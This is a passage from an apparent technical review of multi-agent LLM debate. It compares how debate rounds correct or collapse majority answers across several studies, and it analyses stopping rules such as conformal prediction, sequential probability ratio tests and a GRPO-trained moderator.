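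*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) counted collapses and corrections in debates among three copies of GLM-4.6, an open model from 2025. The agents answered 200 MMLU-Pro questions on their own, then debated them for three rounds.

| | Right after three exchanges | Wrong after three exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right majority in round 1 | 146 | 6 (collapses) | 152 |
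| Wrong majority in round 1 | 5 (corrections) | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy fell by one question, from 76.0% to 75.5%. Debate corrected 5 of the wrong majorities (10.4%) and overturned 6 of the right ones (3.9%). More right majorities than wrong ones changed, despite the lower rate, because the group started with about three times as many of them.

### The accuracy at which gains and losses cancel out

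Write $p$ for the accuracy of the round 1 vote, $c$ for the share of right majorities that collapse, and $k$ for the share of wrong majorities that debate corrects. Accuracy after the debate is

$$p' = p(1-c) + (1-p)k.$$

Debate does harm when the losses $pc$ exceed the gains $(1-p)k$, which happens when

$$p > p^* = \frac{k}{c+k}.$$

For GLM-4.6, $k$ is 5/48 and $c$ is 6/152, so $p^*$ is about 72.5%. The group started a little above that threshold, at 76.0%, and its accuracy fell slightly.

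Now suppose that the group keeps debating and the two rates never change. The distance from the threshold then shrinks by a constant factor:

$$p_{n+1} - p^* = (1-c-k)(p_n - p^*).$$

Here $n$ counts blocks of three exchanges, because each rate covers three exchanges. The factor is 0.856, so each block removes about 14% of the remaining distance to 72.5%. Over three blocks, a group that starts at 76.0% falls to 75.5%, 75.1% and 74.7%, and one that starts at 60.0% rises to 61.8%, 63.3% and 64.7%. Both eventually level off at 72.5%, where corrections and collapses continue in equal numbers, so a flat accuracy curve doesn't prove that the agents have stopped changing their answers.

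Eleven changes are too few to estimate the threshold precisely. With one more correction it would be 76.0%, and with one fewer it would be 67.9%. Assuming constant rates is also a simplification, because the wrong majorities that are easiest to correct probably change first, leaving harder ones for later exchanges.

### Ties and other models

With three agents and more than two possible answers, some questions have no majority. Li, Liu and Yuen counted these questions separately in a further set of debates between models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the number of correct answers the group gained by settling questions that had no majority, minus the number it lost when a correct majority turned into a tie.

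| Model and benchmark (questions) | Collapses | Corrections | Accuracy, round 1 → after three exchanges | Net gain from ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, MMLU-Pro (2,000) | 43 of 1,384 | 78 of 488 | 69.2 → 73.3% | 46 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort, MMLU-Pro (2,000) | 33 of 1,491 | 49 of 402 | 74.6 → 77.0% | 32 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 24 of 737 | 17 of 241 | 73.7 → 73.8% | 8 |
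| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 87 of 472 | 42 of 344 | 47.2 → 47.2% | 45 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hardest MATH problems (1,324) | 72 of 1,037 | 22 of 80 | 78.3 → 81.4% | 91 |

On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Llama-8B agents lost 87 correct majorities and corrected only 42 wrong ones. Accuracy stayed the same because gains on questions that had started without a majority offset this loss. On the MATH problems, gains on such questions turned a loss of 50 questions into a net gain of 41. Part of the benefit of debate in groups of three therefore comes from breaking ties, which a few extra independent votes could also do.

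The threshold differs greatly between models. Excluding ties, it is about 84% for gpt-oss-20b at low effort and 40% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MMLU-Pro. How often agents revise their answers is a poor guide to the threshold. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and of Llama-3.1-8B changed answers about equally often in debate, but Llama's correct majorities collapsed about four times as often (8.5% versus 2.2%).

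Debate clearly improved accuracy in a much larger set of debates from the same study. Four small open models went through 6,525 MMLU-Pro debates, with 804 corrections and 251 collapses, so the vote after three exchanges was 8.5 percentage points more accurate than the round 1 vote. About half of these models' initial majorities were right, far below the level at which collapses would equal corrections. However, Li, Liu and Yuen broke ties alphabetically in this set, so some of the 804 corrections may be ties that the agents settled. Debate also used 12 answers per question, compared with three for the round 1 vote.

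Another control suggests that the gain did not depend much on reading peers' answers. In 12 settings, each agent revised its own answer as many times as in the debate but never saw another agent's. These groups scored 1.4 to 4.8 points lower than the debating groups when a tie counted as wrong. When a tie instead earned the expected score of a random pick among the tied answers, they scored between 1.6 points lower and 0.4 points higher.

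### What later rounds add

The change in accuracy from round 1 to the end of a debate includes the effect of the first exchange, which produced nearly all of the improvement in Ferreira and colleagues' tests. Measuring the effect of later rounds requires a starting point after the agents have begun to read each other's messages.

In *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with different expert personas took turns speaking for seven rounds and voted on a solution at the end of each. Later speakers had therefore read earlier speakers' messages before the first vote. The table compares the seventh vote with the first. WinoGrande asks which noun a pronoun refers to, ETHICS asks for moral judgements, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

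| Benchmark (debates) | Improved | Worsened | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (990) | 37 | 57 | −2.0 points |
| WinoGrande (885) | 60 | 76 | −1.8 points |
| AQUA-RAT (762) | 29 | 36 | −0.9 points |
| GPQA (677) | 55 | 59 | −0.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro (1,119) | 45 | 97 | −4.6 points |
| ETHICS (1,053) | 60 | 86 | −2.5 points |
| IFEval (1,486) | 90 | 175 | −5.7 points |

Accuracy fell on all seven benchmarks. Only MMLU-Pro and IFEval had about twice as many debates worsen as improve, and a difference as small as GPQA's, where 59 debates worsened and 55 improved, could easily be chance. The agents first agreed within two rounds in 99% of debates, so most of the later rounds show what happens when agents are told to continue after agreeing.

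*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of rounds directly. Three agents running a Llama 3 model discussed 330 StrategyQA questions for one to ten rounds before voting, and the researchers ran each length three times. The agents again took turns, so some of them read others' messages even in a one-round debate. A straight line fitted to the results slopes slightly downwards, but accuracy jumped abruptly between nine and ten rounds. Since nothing should make a tenth round special, the jump more likely reflects chance variation, and a gentle slope through ten such points is weak evidence of decline. The results are better evidence that nine more rounds brought no steady gain.

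Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *M3MAD-Bench*, with 500 questions per benchmark. Accuracy fluctuated or levelled off over the rounds for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, where it fell slightly after the first rounds, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images, on MathVista. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that debates cut off after two exchanges usually scored about as well as debates with thirteen.

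### When even two exchanges lower accuracy

Some groups become less accurate from the start of the debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared the vote in round 1 with the vote after two exchanges for ten groups of three agents running GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. They used 100 questions per benchmark and five runs. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

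| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| 3 Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
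| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Average | −3.4 | −3.4 | +0.3 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, accuracy rose in six groups and the average change was close to zero. Agents can check each other's working line by line on a word problem, but the answer to a question about everyday knowledge often depends on which of two plausible options sounds better. The accuracy of the three GPT agents, the strongest single-model group, barely changed on any benchmark.

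In one of the biggest losses, the accuracy of three Mistral agents on MMLU fell from 33.6% to 24.4%, slightly below the score expected from blind guessing. Part of the drop seems to be a scoring problem, because agents that had only adopted each other's mistakes would still know the answers to some questions. The scoring program may have failed to read some of the later answers.

Wynn and colleagues also found that agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right in both exchanges. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 mostly newer models and found that changes from wrong to right were twice as common as the reverse. These counts depend on starting accuracy as well as on persuasion. If 80% of answers start out right, and a right answer is a quarter as likely to become wrong as a wrong answer is to become right, the two kinds of change occur equally often.

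### Twelve exchanges and unanimous errors

Accuracy can stay level while agreement among the agents changes. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tracked both in *Who Convinced Whom?*, using three copies each of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Their questions covered knowledge, moral judgement and the refusal of harmful requests. In a control called reflection, agents revised their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's.

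The main debates ran for three exchanges, and debates on a subset of 600 questions ran for twelve. In the last row, contested questions are those on which the agents did not all agree in round 1.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, round 1 vote → after three exchanges | 88.0 → 89.2% | 77.3 → 77.8% | up 1.2 points |
| All three agents wrong with the same answer, reflection / debate | 6.6 / 9.8% | 11.8 / 19.2% | 3.6 points higher in debate |
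| Groups in which no agent changed its answer after the first exchange, reflection / debate | 80 / 90% | 14 / 70% | 67 / 88% |
| Contested questions with a unanimous answer after twelve exchanges, reflection / debate | 36.8 / 98.9% | 35.9 / 93.8% | 35.4 / 97.5% |

The accuracy figures exclude questions with unreadable answers, because counting those as wrong would have tripled debate's apparent gain to about three points. Llama's small overall gain is within the margin of error, but its accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions and fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions.

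Unanimous wrong answers became more common in all three models, although none of the models became less accurate overall. This can happen because debate turns many two-to-one splits into unanimous answers, including wrong ones. After three exchanges, Qwen groups were wrong on 10.8% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so anyone who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would have missed about nine in ten errors.

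When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it agreed on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. When that majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups each became unanimous on the same wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under reflection.

By the twelfth exchange, Qwen groups had agreed on a wrong answer to 13.7% of all 600 questions under debate, compared with 8.8% under reflection. On contested questions with a known answer, the rate across the three models ranged from 40% to 57% under debate and from 9% to 21% under reflection. These ranges are based on only about 45 groups, so the exact values are uncertain.

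In the third row of the table, accuracy levels off for a different reason than in the GLM-4.6 calculation, where gains and losses balanced. Most groups' accuracy stops changing after the first exchange, whatever level it has reached. Between the sixth and eleventh exchanges, accuracy changed by about half a percentage point, while the agents wrote about eight million tokens.

### Cases in which accuracy kept rising

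Longer debate helped in some tests. Wu and colleagues used vision-language models that read the earlier discussion as a compressed image, and accuracy on GSM8K was still rising at round 8. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 also gained almost five points on GSM8K between the second and thirteenth exchanges, though the test used few questions.

Both gains come from arithmetic word problems, where Wynn and colleagues also saw the best results. These problems take many steps, so agents can make mistakes in several places and may not find them all in one round. In Becker and colleagues' debates, scores fell most on MMLU-Pro and IFEval. Those tests differ from GSM8K in subject and format, but the studies also used different models and procedures. No one has yet shown that the type of question explains the difference in results.

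Accuracy on difficult questions can also rise a lot over a few exchanges. On 198 GPQA questions, Li, Liu and Yuen recorded 47 corrections and 10 collapses for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Mistral Small 4 had 21 corrections and 20 collapses on the same questions, so its accuracy barely changed.

### Conformity

Researchers have proposed several reasons why longer debates fail to improve accuracy. The first is conformity, where an agent gives up a right answer because others disagree. Wynn and colleagues found that agents were more likely to drop a right answer when fewer other agents shared it, and most likely when none did. But an agent whose answer no one else shares is often unsure of it too, and might have changed it without reading the other agents' messages.

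Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, after they had read the prompt but before they had written anything, and forced them to choose an option. In debate, 65% of Qwen's changes were already settled at that point, compared with 22% in the reflection control. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. In many cases, then, the agent's written explanation cannot have produced the change, because the decision came first.

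Agents also responded to their peers' reasoning, not just to the number of votes for each answer. When Qwen read only a disagreeing peer's answer, the odds of that answer over its own typically rose by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.7 when it read the reasoning without the final answer. But persuasive reasoning can be wrong, and it may then do as much damage as a mistaken majority.

In the same experiments, an agent gave a peer's message more weight when Batra and colleagues labelled it as the agent's own, which complicates the idea that agents defer to others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the label tripled the odds of the answer in the message. Choi and colleagues had found that labels pushed the same model towards its peer's answer. The results may differ because Choi and colleagues looked at answers given after the agent had written its reasoning, while Batra and colleagues looked at its preference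 before any reasoning.

Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. The agents still gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

Kaesberg and colleagues found a related effect when they asked agents whether to challenge a group's final answer. Agents that could also see the discussion behind the answer were less likely to challenge it, by 10% overall and by 60% on StrategyQA. Challenges did not improve results overall, so more of them would not have helped much in this test.

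### Lost independence

Agents can also fail together without anyone abandoning a right answer. Batra and colleagues measure this with the same formula for equivalent independent votes that Nguyen and colleagues use. On contested questions, three debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve exchanges. Under reflection, they were worth 1.70 to 2.10. A value of 1.02 means a correlation of about 0.97, so the three agents were almost always right or wrong together.

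Agreement almost automatically produces a value near one. If all three agents give the same answer every time, they are worth one voter, whether a sound argument convinced them or they copied a mistake. The final vote can then no longer correct anything, because no disagreement is left, but this loss of independence doesn't prove that debate lowered accuracy. In the martingale model, too, each agent stays as accurate on average as before while the votes become more correlated.

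Shared error was also the largest category when the M3MAD-Bench researchers classified 100 failed debates by hand. In 65% of them, agents reinforced each other's incorrect assumptions. In another 17%, a correct answer appeared but did not become the final one. Cases in which a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus or the discussion itself deteriorated made up at most 18% combined. The sample doesn't show how often debate caused the failure, because it includes only failed debates, and many of the groups that shared an error may have held it before they exchanged any messages.

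### Longer prompts

If agents receive the whole history, every exchange lengthens the prompt. The question and the useful arguments then make up less of it, and the shortage of room that Nguyen and colleagues describe gets worse. Judges can have similar trouble with long transcripts, even when the debaters do not.

Longer prompts cannot explain why accuracy stayed flat or fell in most of the experiments here, because their prompts stopped growing early. Agents in Kaesberg and colleagues' debates could remember at most two rounds. In the voting debates of Becker and colleagues, agents saw one previous round and the solution that had won that round's vote. Batra and colleagues passed on only the latest responses. Longer prompts remain a plausible cause in systems that keep every message, as the code released by Du and colleagues does.

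Responses can become longer even when the history does not. In Batra and colleagues' debates, Llama's responses grew by an average of 573 characters between the first and eleventh exchanges, and Qwen's by 224. A tight limit on output length would cut off more responses in later rounds, and the missing answers would look like a decline in reasoning. Batra and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 tokens because the 512-token limit in the procedure they copied would have cut off the final answer in 28% to 50% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses.

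### Drift from the question

Becker and colleagues propose that agents gradually move away from the task, and call this problem drift. They measure it by scoring the group's solution after every round. If $M_r$ is the score after round $r$, the change in that round is $M_r - M_{r-1}$, and a debate has drifted if these changes add up to less than zero. The intermediate scores cancel, so a debate has drifted if its last score is lower than its first.

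On a multiple-choice question, drift by this definition means that an answer goes from right to wrong, so measuring it doesn't show why the answer changed. An agent can cause drift by making an arithmetic mistake while staying on topic. A discussion that rambles but keeps its correct answer has no drift.

The definition also makes drift look far more common in tasks with free-form answers. Drift occurred at some point in 89% of paraphrasing debates but in only 7% of StrategyQA debates. The free-form score measures similarity to a reference text, so a slight change of wording can lower it, whereas the score on a yes-or-no question can fall only if the answer changes. The share of drifting debates that later regained their earlier score ranged from 9% in translation to 45% on ETHICS.

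To look for causes, Becker and colleagues asked eight experts to read 170 debates that had drifted. The most common problem was a lack of progress, in 35% of the debates, followed by low-quality feedback in 26% and a lack of clarity in 25%. A lack of progress means that agents went over the same ground, which is different from wandering off the question. In one example, an agent with the persona of an English instructor introduced a logical error and the others accepted it without question, which could equally be described as conformity.

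The experts read no debates that had gone well. Repetition and vague feedback may be just as common when the group keeps a right answer, especially since most groups agree early and have little left to discuss. The coding therefore identifies possible causes, but without that comparison it can't show that any of them makes a debate more likely to fail.

### Why long debates are wrong more often

When a system lets debates end early, length and accuracy can be strongly linked. In one set of results from October 2026, debates that ended in one round were right 82% of the time and longer ones 46% of the time. Harder questions cause more disagreement, which prolongs debates, so this 36-point gap doesn't show that further discussion lowered accuracy.

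An invented example shows that this alone can produce a gap of that size. Three agents answer yes-or-no questions independently. Each agent is right with probability 0.95 on half of the questions and with probability 0.4 on the other half, which are misleading. A debate ends after round 1 if all three agree. Otherwise it continues, but no agent ever changes its answer, and a majority vote decides.

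| | Ends in round 1 | Continues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of easy questions | 86% | 14% |
| Share of misleading questions | 28% | 72% |
| Accuracy of the final answer | 81% | 49% |

The longer debates are 32 points less accurate, although the discussion in them has no effect. The real gap could therefore occur whether discussion is harmful, useless, or even helpful. For example, if the majority had initially been right in 40% of the longer debates, a final score of 46% would be an improvement.

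The accuracy of the same debates in round 1 would show which of these is true. Researchers can also avoid the problem by running every debate to the same length and recording the vote after each round, as Becker and colleagues did. Kaesberg and colleagues avoided it by testing every question at each number of rounds.

Experiments with a fixed number of rounds make agents keep debating easy questions that a practical system would already have finished. When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents stop as soon as a majority agreed, 80% of debates on MMLU ended in the first round. A decline in accuracy over seven compulsory rounds may come partly from debates that would have stopped there, so it is weak evidence of whether another round helps agents who still disagree.

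Groups that disagree early have the most to gain or lose from debate. In Li, Liu and Yuen's data, disagreement in round 1 was a good predictor that a correct majority would later collapse, but it also preceded corrections. Of 253 collapses in a slightly larger set of 6,925 debates, 59% began in the first exchange, 19% in the second and 23% in the third, so stopping after one exchange would have been too late to prevent most of them.

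## When to stop a debate, and when not to start one

Some groups settle at once and others change their answers late, so no single number of rounds suits every question. A stopping rule sets the end of each debate individually. Before any agent has read another's answer, a gate determines whether to debate at all. If not, the group can simply vote on its initial answers.

| Rule | The debate ends when | Evidence used |
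|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | the preset round is over | none from the debate itself |
| Unanimity, or an agreement threshold | enough agents give the same answer | the current answers |
| Stable majority | the most common answer has stayed the same for a set number of rounds | answers from successive rounds |
| Falling uncertainty | a measure of the agents' doubt is low enough or stops changing | word probabilities, or hedging in the messages |
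| Statistical test | a score passes a calibrated threshold | stated probabilities or a judge's ratings |
| Trained moderator | a model trained for the job outputs a stop command | the question and the latest messages |

Statistical tests and trained moderators need questions with known answers, so their designers can check whether the stopping signal correlates with correct answers. Designers of the other rules assume that it does. A fixed number of rounds is still hard to beat on compute, as the sparse debates among eight agents showed.

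Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *GAM-Agent*, use uncertainty to decide when to start and stop debates between models that read images. Their system estimates each agent's uncertainty from the probabilities of the words it generates or, if these are unavailable, from hedging words in its text. A debate starts if average uncertainty is above a threshold or the agents' claims conflict. It ends when uncertainty is below the same threshold, when uncertainty has barely changed since the previous round, or after a maximum number of rounds.

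The conditions for starting and stopping a debate work poorly together when confident agents disagree. Their disagreement starts a debate, but their uncertainty is already low enough to end it, so the debate stops after one round unless the arguments make them less sure.

### Agreement before and after reading

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability 0.7. If they answer independently, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right in 93% of cases. If two of them instead copy the third, the group is always unanimous but right in only 70% of cases. Debating agents fall somewhere between these extremes, and a rule that uses only their current answers has no way to determine where.

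In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debated each of 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions, drawn from eight subjects, for three exchanges. The three models already agreed in round 1 on 2,195 questions, and 117 of these debates (5.3%) ended with all three on the same wrong answer. On the other 1,963 questions, where the models did not all agree in round 1, 469 debates (23.9%) ended that way.

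The exchanges may not have caused these errors, because questions that cause disagreement are harder. Averaged over the eight subjects, majority-vote accuracy rose from 79.4% in round 1 to 82.8% after one exchange and 83.7% after three. But a rule that stops at unanimity doesn't distinguish agreement in round 1, which is wrong about 5% of the time, from agreement reached after an exchange, which is wrong about a quarter of the time.

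### Stopping when only one answer remains plausible

Wang and colleagues replace the check for agreement with a method called conformal prediction, which keeps a set of plausible answers. Each agent writes down a probability for every option, and a program averages them into $P$. The designer first runs the debate on $n$ calibration questions with known answers and records for each one

$$s_i = 1 - P(\text{correct answer}).$$

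A high score means the agents assigned the correct answer a low probability. The designer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate. For a new question, the set contains every option whose average probability is at least $1-\hat q$.

With 99 calibration questions and a miss rate of 5%, for instance, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If that score is 0.9, an option needs an average probability of at least 10% to enter the set. If the average probabilities for a question are 80%, 15%, 3% and 2%, two options enter the set, and the system passes both to a human. If they are 92%, 5%, 2% and 1%, only one option enters, and the system gives that answer. If no option reaches the threshold, the system sends the question to a full review.

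If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The score therefore falls at or below the threshold at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, the set contains the correct answer. This guarantee holds even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate, although poor probabilities make the sets larger.

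The guarantee applies to all questions taken together, at a round chosen in advance. It does not cover the accuracy of sets with a single answer, or the stopping rule that Wang and colleagues tested, which ends the debate at the first round whose set has exactly one answer. With four rounds, that rule has four chances to stop on a wrong answer. If each round's sets miss the correct answer on a different 5% of questions, the misses could affect up to 20% of questions.

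A designer could restore the guarantee by allowing a miss rate of only 1.25% per round, but the sets would then be nearly useless. At 1%, the average set for law questions after three exchanges contained 9.2 of the ten options, and no law question ever reached a single answer. Debate made this problem worse because, as agents grew more confident, they gave the correct answer almost no probability on the questions they got wrong, which pushed the threshold to a level that nearly every option could pass.

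The table compares the rule at a 5% miss rate with consensus stopping, which ends the debate once all agents agree. LogiQA is a set of logic questions. An average stopping round of 1.80 means an average of 0.8 exchanges. The stopping-round averages cover only settled questions, and the accuracy figures leave out debates that settled in the last round.

| Subject or benchmark (questions) | Average stopping round: consensus / conformal | Questions settled: consensus / conformal | Accuracy when settled: consensus / conformal |
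|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering (485) | 1.80 / 1.67 | 90.1 / 52.6% | 82.6 / 95.5% |
| Law (551) | 1.81 / 2.24 | 87.7 / 6.2% | 67.9 / 90.0% |
| Chemistry (566) | 1.63 / 1.57 | 95.2 / 78.8% | 90.0 / 96.8% |
| Physics (650) | 1.55 / 1.53 | 95.1 / 87.2% | 90.9 / 95.7% |
| Mathematics (676) | 1.43 / 1.29 | 97.8 / 98.2% | 94.9 / 94.6% |
| Economics (422) | 1.36 / 1.46 | 96.0 / 73.9% | 87.9 / 93.9% |
| Health (409) | 1.50 / 1.66 | 93.4 / 34.2% | 84.8 / 93.0% |
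| Psychology (399) | 1.39 / 1.38 | 96.7 / 54.1% | 83.7 / 94.7% |
| LogiQA (4,339) | 1.51 / 2.38 | 97.1 / 25.7% | 75.6 / 89.2% |
| GPQA (273) | 1.84 / 2.21 | 93.4 / 35.2% | 75.3 / 91.7% |

On the eight MMLU-Pro subjects, consensus stopping ended debates at round 1.36 to 1.81 on average and settled 87.7% to 97.8% of questions. The conformal rule was more accurate in seven of the eight subjects, mainly because it left hard questions to humans. Wang and colleagues call this a selection effect and do not claim that the agents reasoned better. Of 100 engineering questions, consensus stopping settles about 90 and gets 16 of them wrong, while the conformal rule settles about 53 and gets two or three wrong. The largest accuracy gain, 22.1 points in law, is based on only 30 questions, 27 of which the conformal rule got right.

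Simpler rules did about as well as the conformal method. At the end of the debates, the agents were unanimously wrong on 586 questions and unanimously right on 3,434. The conformal sets would have sent 81.9% of the wrong cases and 31.9% of the right ones to a human. A rule that acts on the top answer only if its average probability is at least 95% would have sent 79.4% of the wrong cases and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method would therefore have caught about 15 more errors but referred about 175 more correct answers. Unlike the simpler rule, it also provides the guarantee at a fixed round and a shortlist for the human.

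A simpler rule would be to act only when the agents agree in round 1. It would have settled 53% of the questions with about 95% accuracy, assuming hardly any of those groups changed their answer later. The conformal rule settled about 63% with similar accuracy, but it required the agents to debate for more rounds and state probabilities.

### A sequential test on a judge's scores

Statisticians use Wald's sequential probability ratio test to end a clinical trial as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applies it to debate. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the agents' positions agree, from 0 to 1. The test compares two hypotheses, that the agents have converged and that they have not. If $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the distributions of scores under each, the evidence after $R$ rounds is

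$$\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \log\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}.$$

The debate ends as converged when this total reaches $\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ and as not converged when it falls to $\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of wrongly declaring convergence and $\beta$ the tolerated rate of wrongly ruling it out. If both are 5%, the thresholds are about +2.94 and −2.94, which correspond to odds of 19 to 1 for or against convergence.

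In Morandi's worked example, the average score is 0.67 for converged groups and 0.37 for the rest. A score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the running total, which ends the debate at once. A score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93 and also ends it. A score of 0.65 adds only 1.50, so the debate continues, but a second 0.65 brings the total to 2.99 and ends it.

The test assumes that rounds are independent, so in that last case it counts the second 0.65 as new evidence and raises the odds of convergence from about 4.5 to 1 to about 20 to 1. But if the agents merely repeated their answers, the judge has scored the same situation twice, and the second score adds almost no information. Successive rounds clearly aren't independent, because agents read the previous round before they write the next.

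Morandi simulated the effect of correlation between successive scores. At a correlation of 0.41, the error rates were 4.4% and 4.8%, within the 5% target. At 0.6, they rose to 6.5% and 7.2%. He considers correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 plausible for real debates but did not measure them. The actual correlations could be much higher, since most groups in Batra and colleagues' debates never changed an answer after the first exchange.

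The hypotheses themselves also have problems. Morandi defines a group that has not converged as one that warrants another round, yet the debate ends when there is strong evidence that the group has not converged. The test assumes that the group's state stays the same throughout, although another exchange is meant to change it.

In the tests with real models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered up to 200 questions per benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 also served as the judge. The call counts suggest that "five rounds" means four exchanges.

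| | Vote in round 1 | Vote after five rounds | Sequential test, up to eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| GSM8K: model calls per question | 3 | 15 | 4.1 |
| MMLU: accuracy | 94.4% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| MMLU: model calls per question | 3 | 15 | 32 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. On GSM8K, the test ended 98% of debates in round 1, before any agent had read another's answer. Debate with this test used 3.7 times fewer calls than the five-round debate, but a plain vote used even fewer and was at least as accurate.

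On MMLU, 99.5% of debates ran to the limit of eight rounds. For these tests, Morandi had fitted one of the two distributions to debates that ended with a right answer and the other to debates that ended with a wrong one. The judge's average score was 0.93 for the right debates and 0.95 for the wrong ones, so its ratings of agreement did not indicate whether an answer was correct. He considers this a useful warning that designers can get from calibration before they run the full system. The warning rests on little data, because he calibrated on only 40 questions per benchmark. At these accuracies, 40 questions would include about two wrong debates on MMLU and most likely none or one on GSM8K.

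### Training a moderator to stop

In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide when to stop a debate. After each round, the model reads the question and the latest messages, then either continues the debate or stops it and gives the final answer, so it acts as both moderator and judge. The training data came from debates among Llama-3.1-8B agents on 1,000 questions, half from GSM8K and half from MMLU. Each training example contains two agents' messages from one round.

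The moderator earns rewards for three things:

- writing its decision in a format that the program can read
- stopping when at least one agent has the correct answer, or continuing when neither does
- giving the correct answer when it stops

For each example, the training program draws eight outputs, compares their total rewards, and makes the above-average ones more likely. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

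These rewards depend only on the current round. If neither agent is right, continuing earns the same reward whether or not the next exchange would correct them. The moderator therefore learns to recognise whether a correct answer is present, but is not directly trained to predict whether more debate would produce one.

In the main test, two Llama-3.1-8B agents debated for up to five exchanges. AMC is a set of 83 competition problems, MATH500 is a subset of MATH, and the other benchmarks have 500 questions each.

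| How the debate ends and who gives the answer | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debate: one agent reasoning step by step | 83.4% | 16.9% | 33.6% | 67.4% | 62.6% | 52.8% |
| Majority vote | 79.0% | 25.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% | 61.8% | 52.0% |
| Consensus | 81.8% | 22.9% | 27.2% | 69.8% | 64.0% | 53.1% |
| Prompted judge | 80.0% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 62.0% | 52.8% |
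| Moderator before training | 79.8% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 68.8% | 61.6% | 52.7% |
| Trained moderator | 83.8% | 27.7% | 35.8% | 72.0% | 67.2% | 57.3% |
| Trained moderator stops, majority vote answers | 79.4% | 24.1% | 29.4% | 66.2% | 62.4% | 52.3% |
| Trained moderator stops, prompted judge answers | 80.4% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 66.8% | 62.2% | 54.1% |
| Fixed length, trained moderator answers | 81.8% | 24.1% | 28.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 51.9% |

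The trained moderator averaged about four points more than consensus stopping. Majority vote is a weak comparison here because two agents that disagree always tie. With three agents, the moderator still averaged 56.2%, compared with 51.7% for consensus stopping and 53.5% for a prompted judge.

Better stopping explains little of this gain by itself. When the trained moderator chose only when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, the average was almost the same as for majority vote alone. Using the moderator only for the final answer didn't help either. Hu and colleagues found that training mainly improved how often the moderator chose the right answer once it had appeared. On MMLU, the untrained moderator missed 77 of the 385 right answers that came up, and the trained one missed 15 of 351. The trained moderator's counts match its final scores exactly, so it apparently never supplied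 a right answer that neither agent had given.

It also used 24% to 78% fewer tokens than consensus stopping, depending on the benchmark. But on GSM8K, it used about ten times as many tokens as a single agent reasoning step by step and scored 0.4 points higher.

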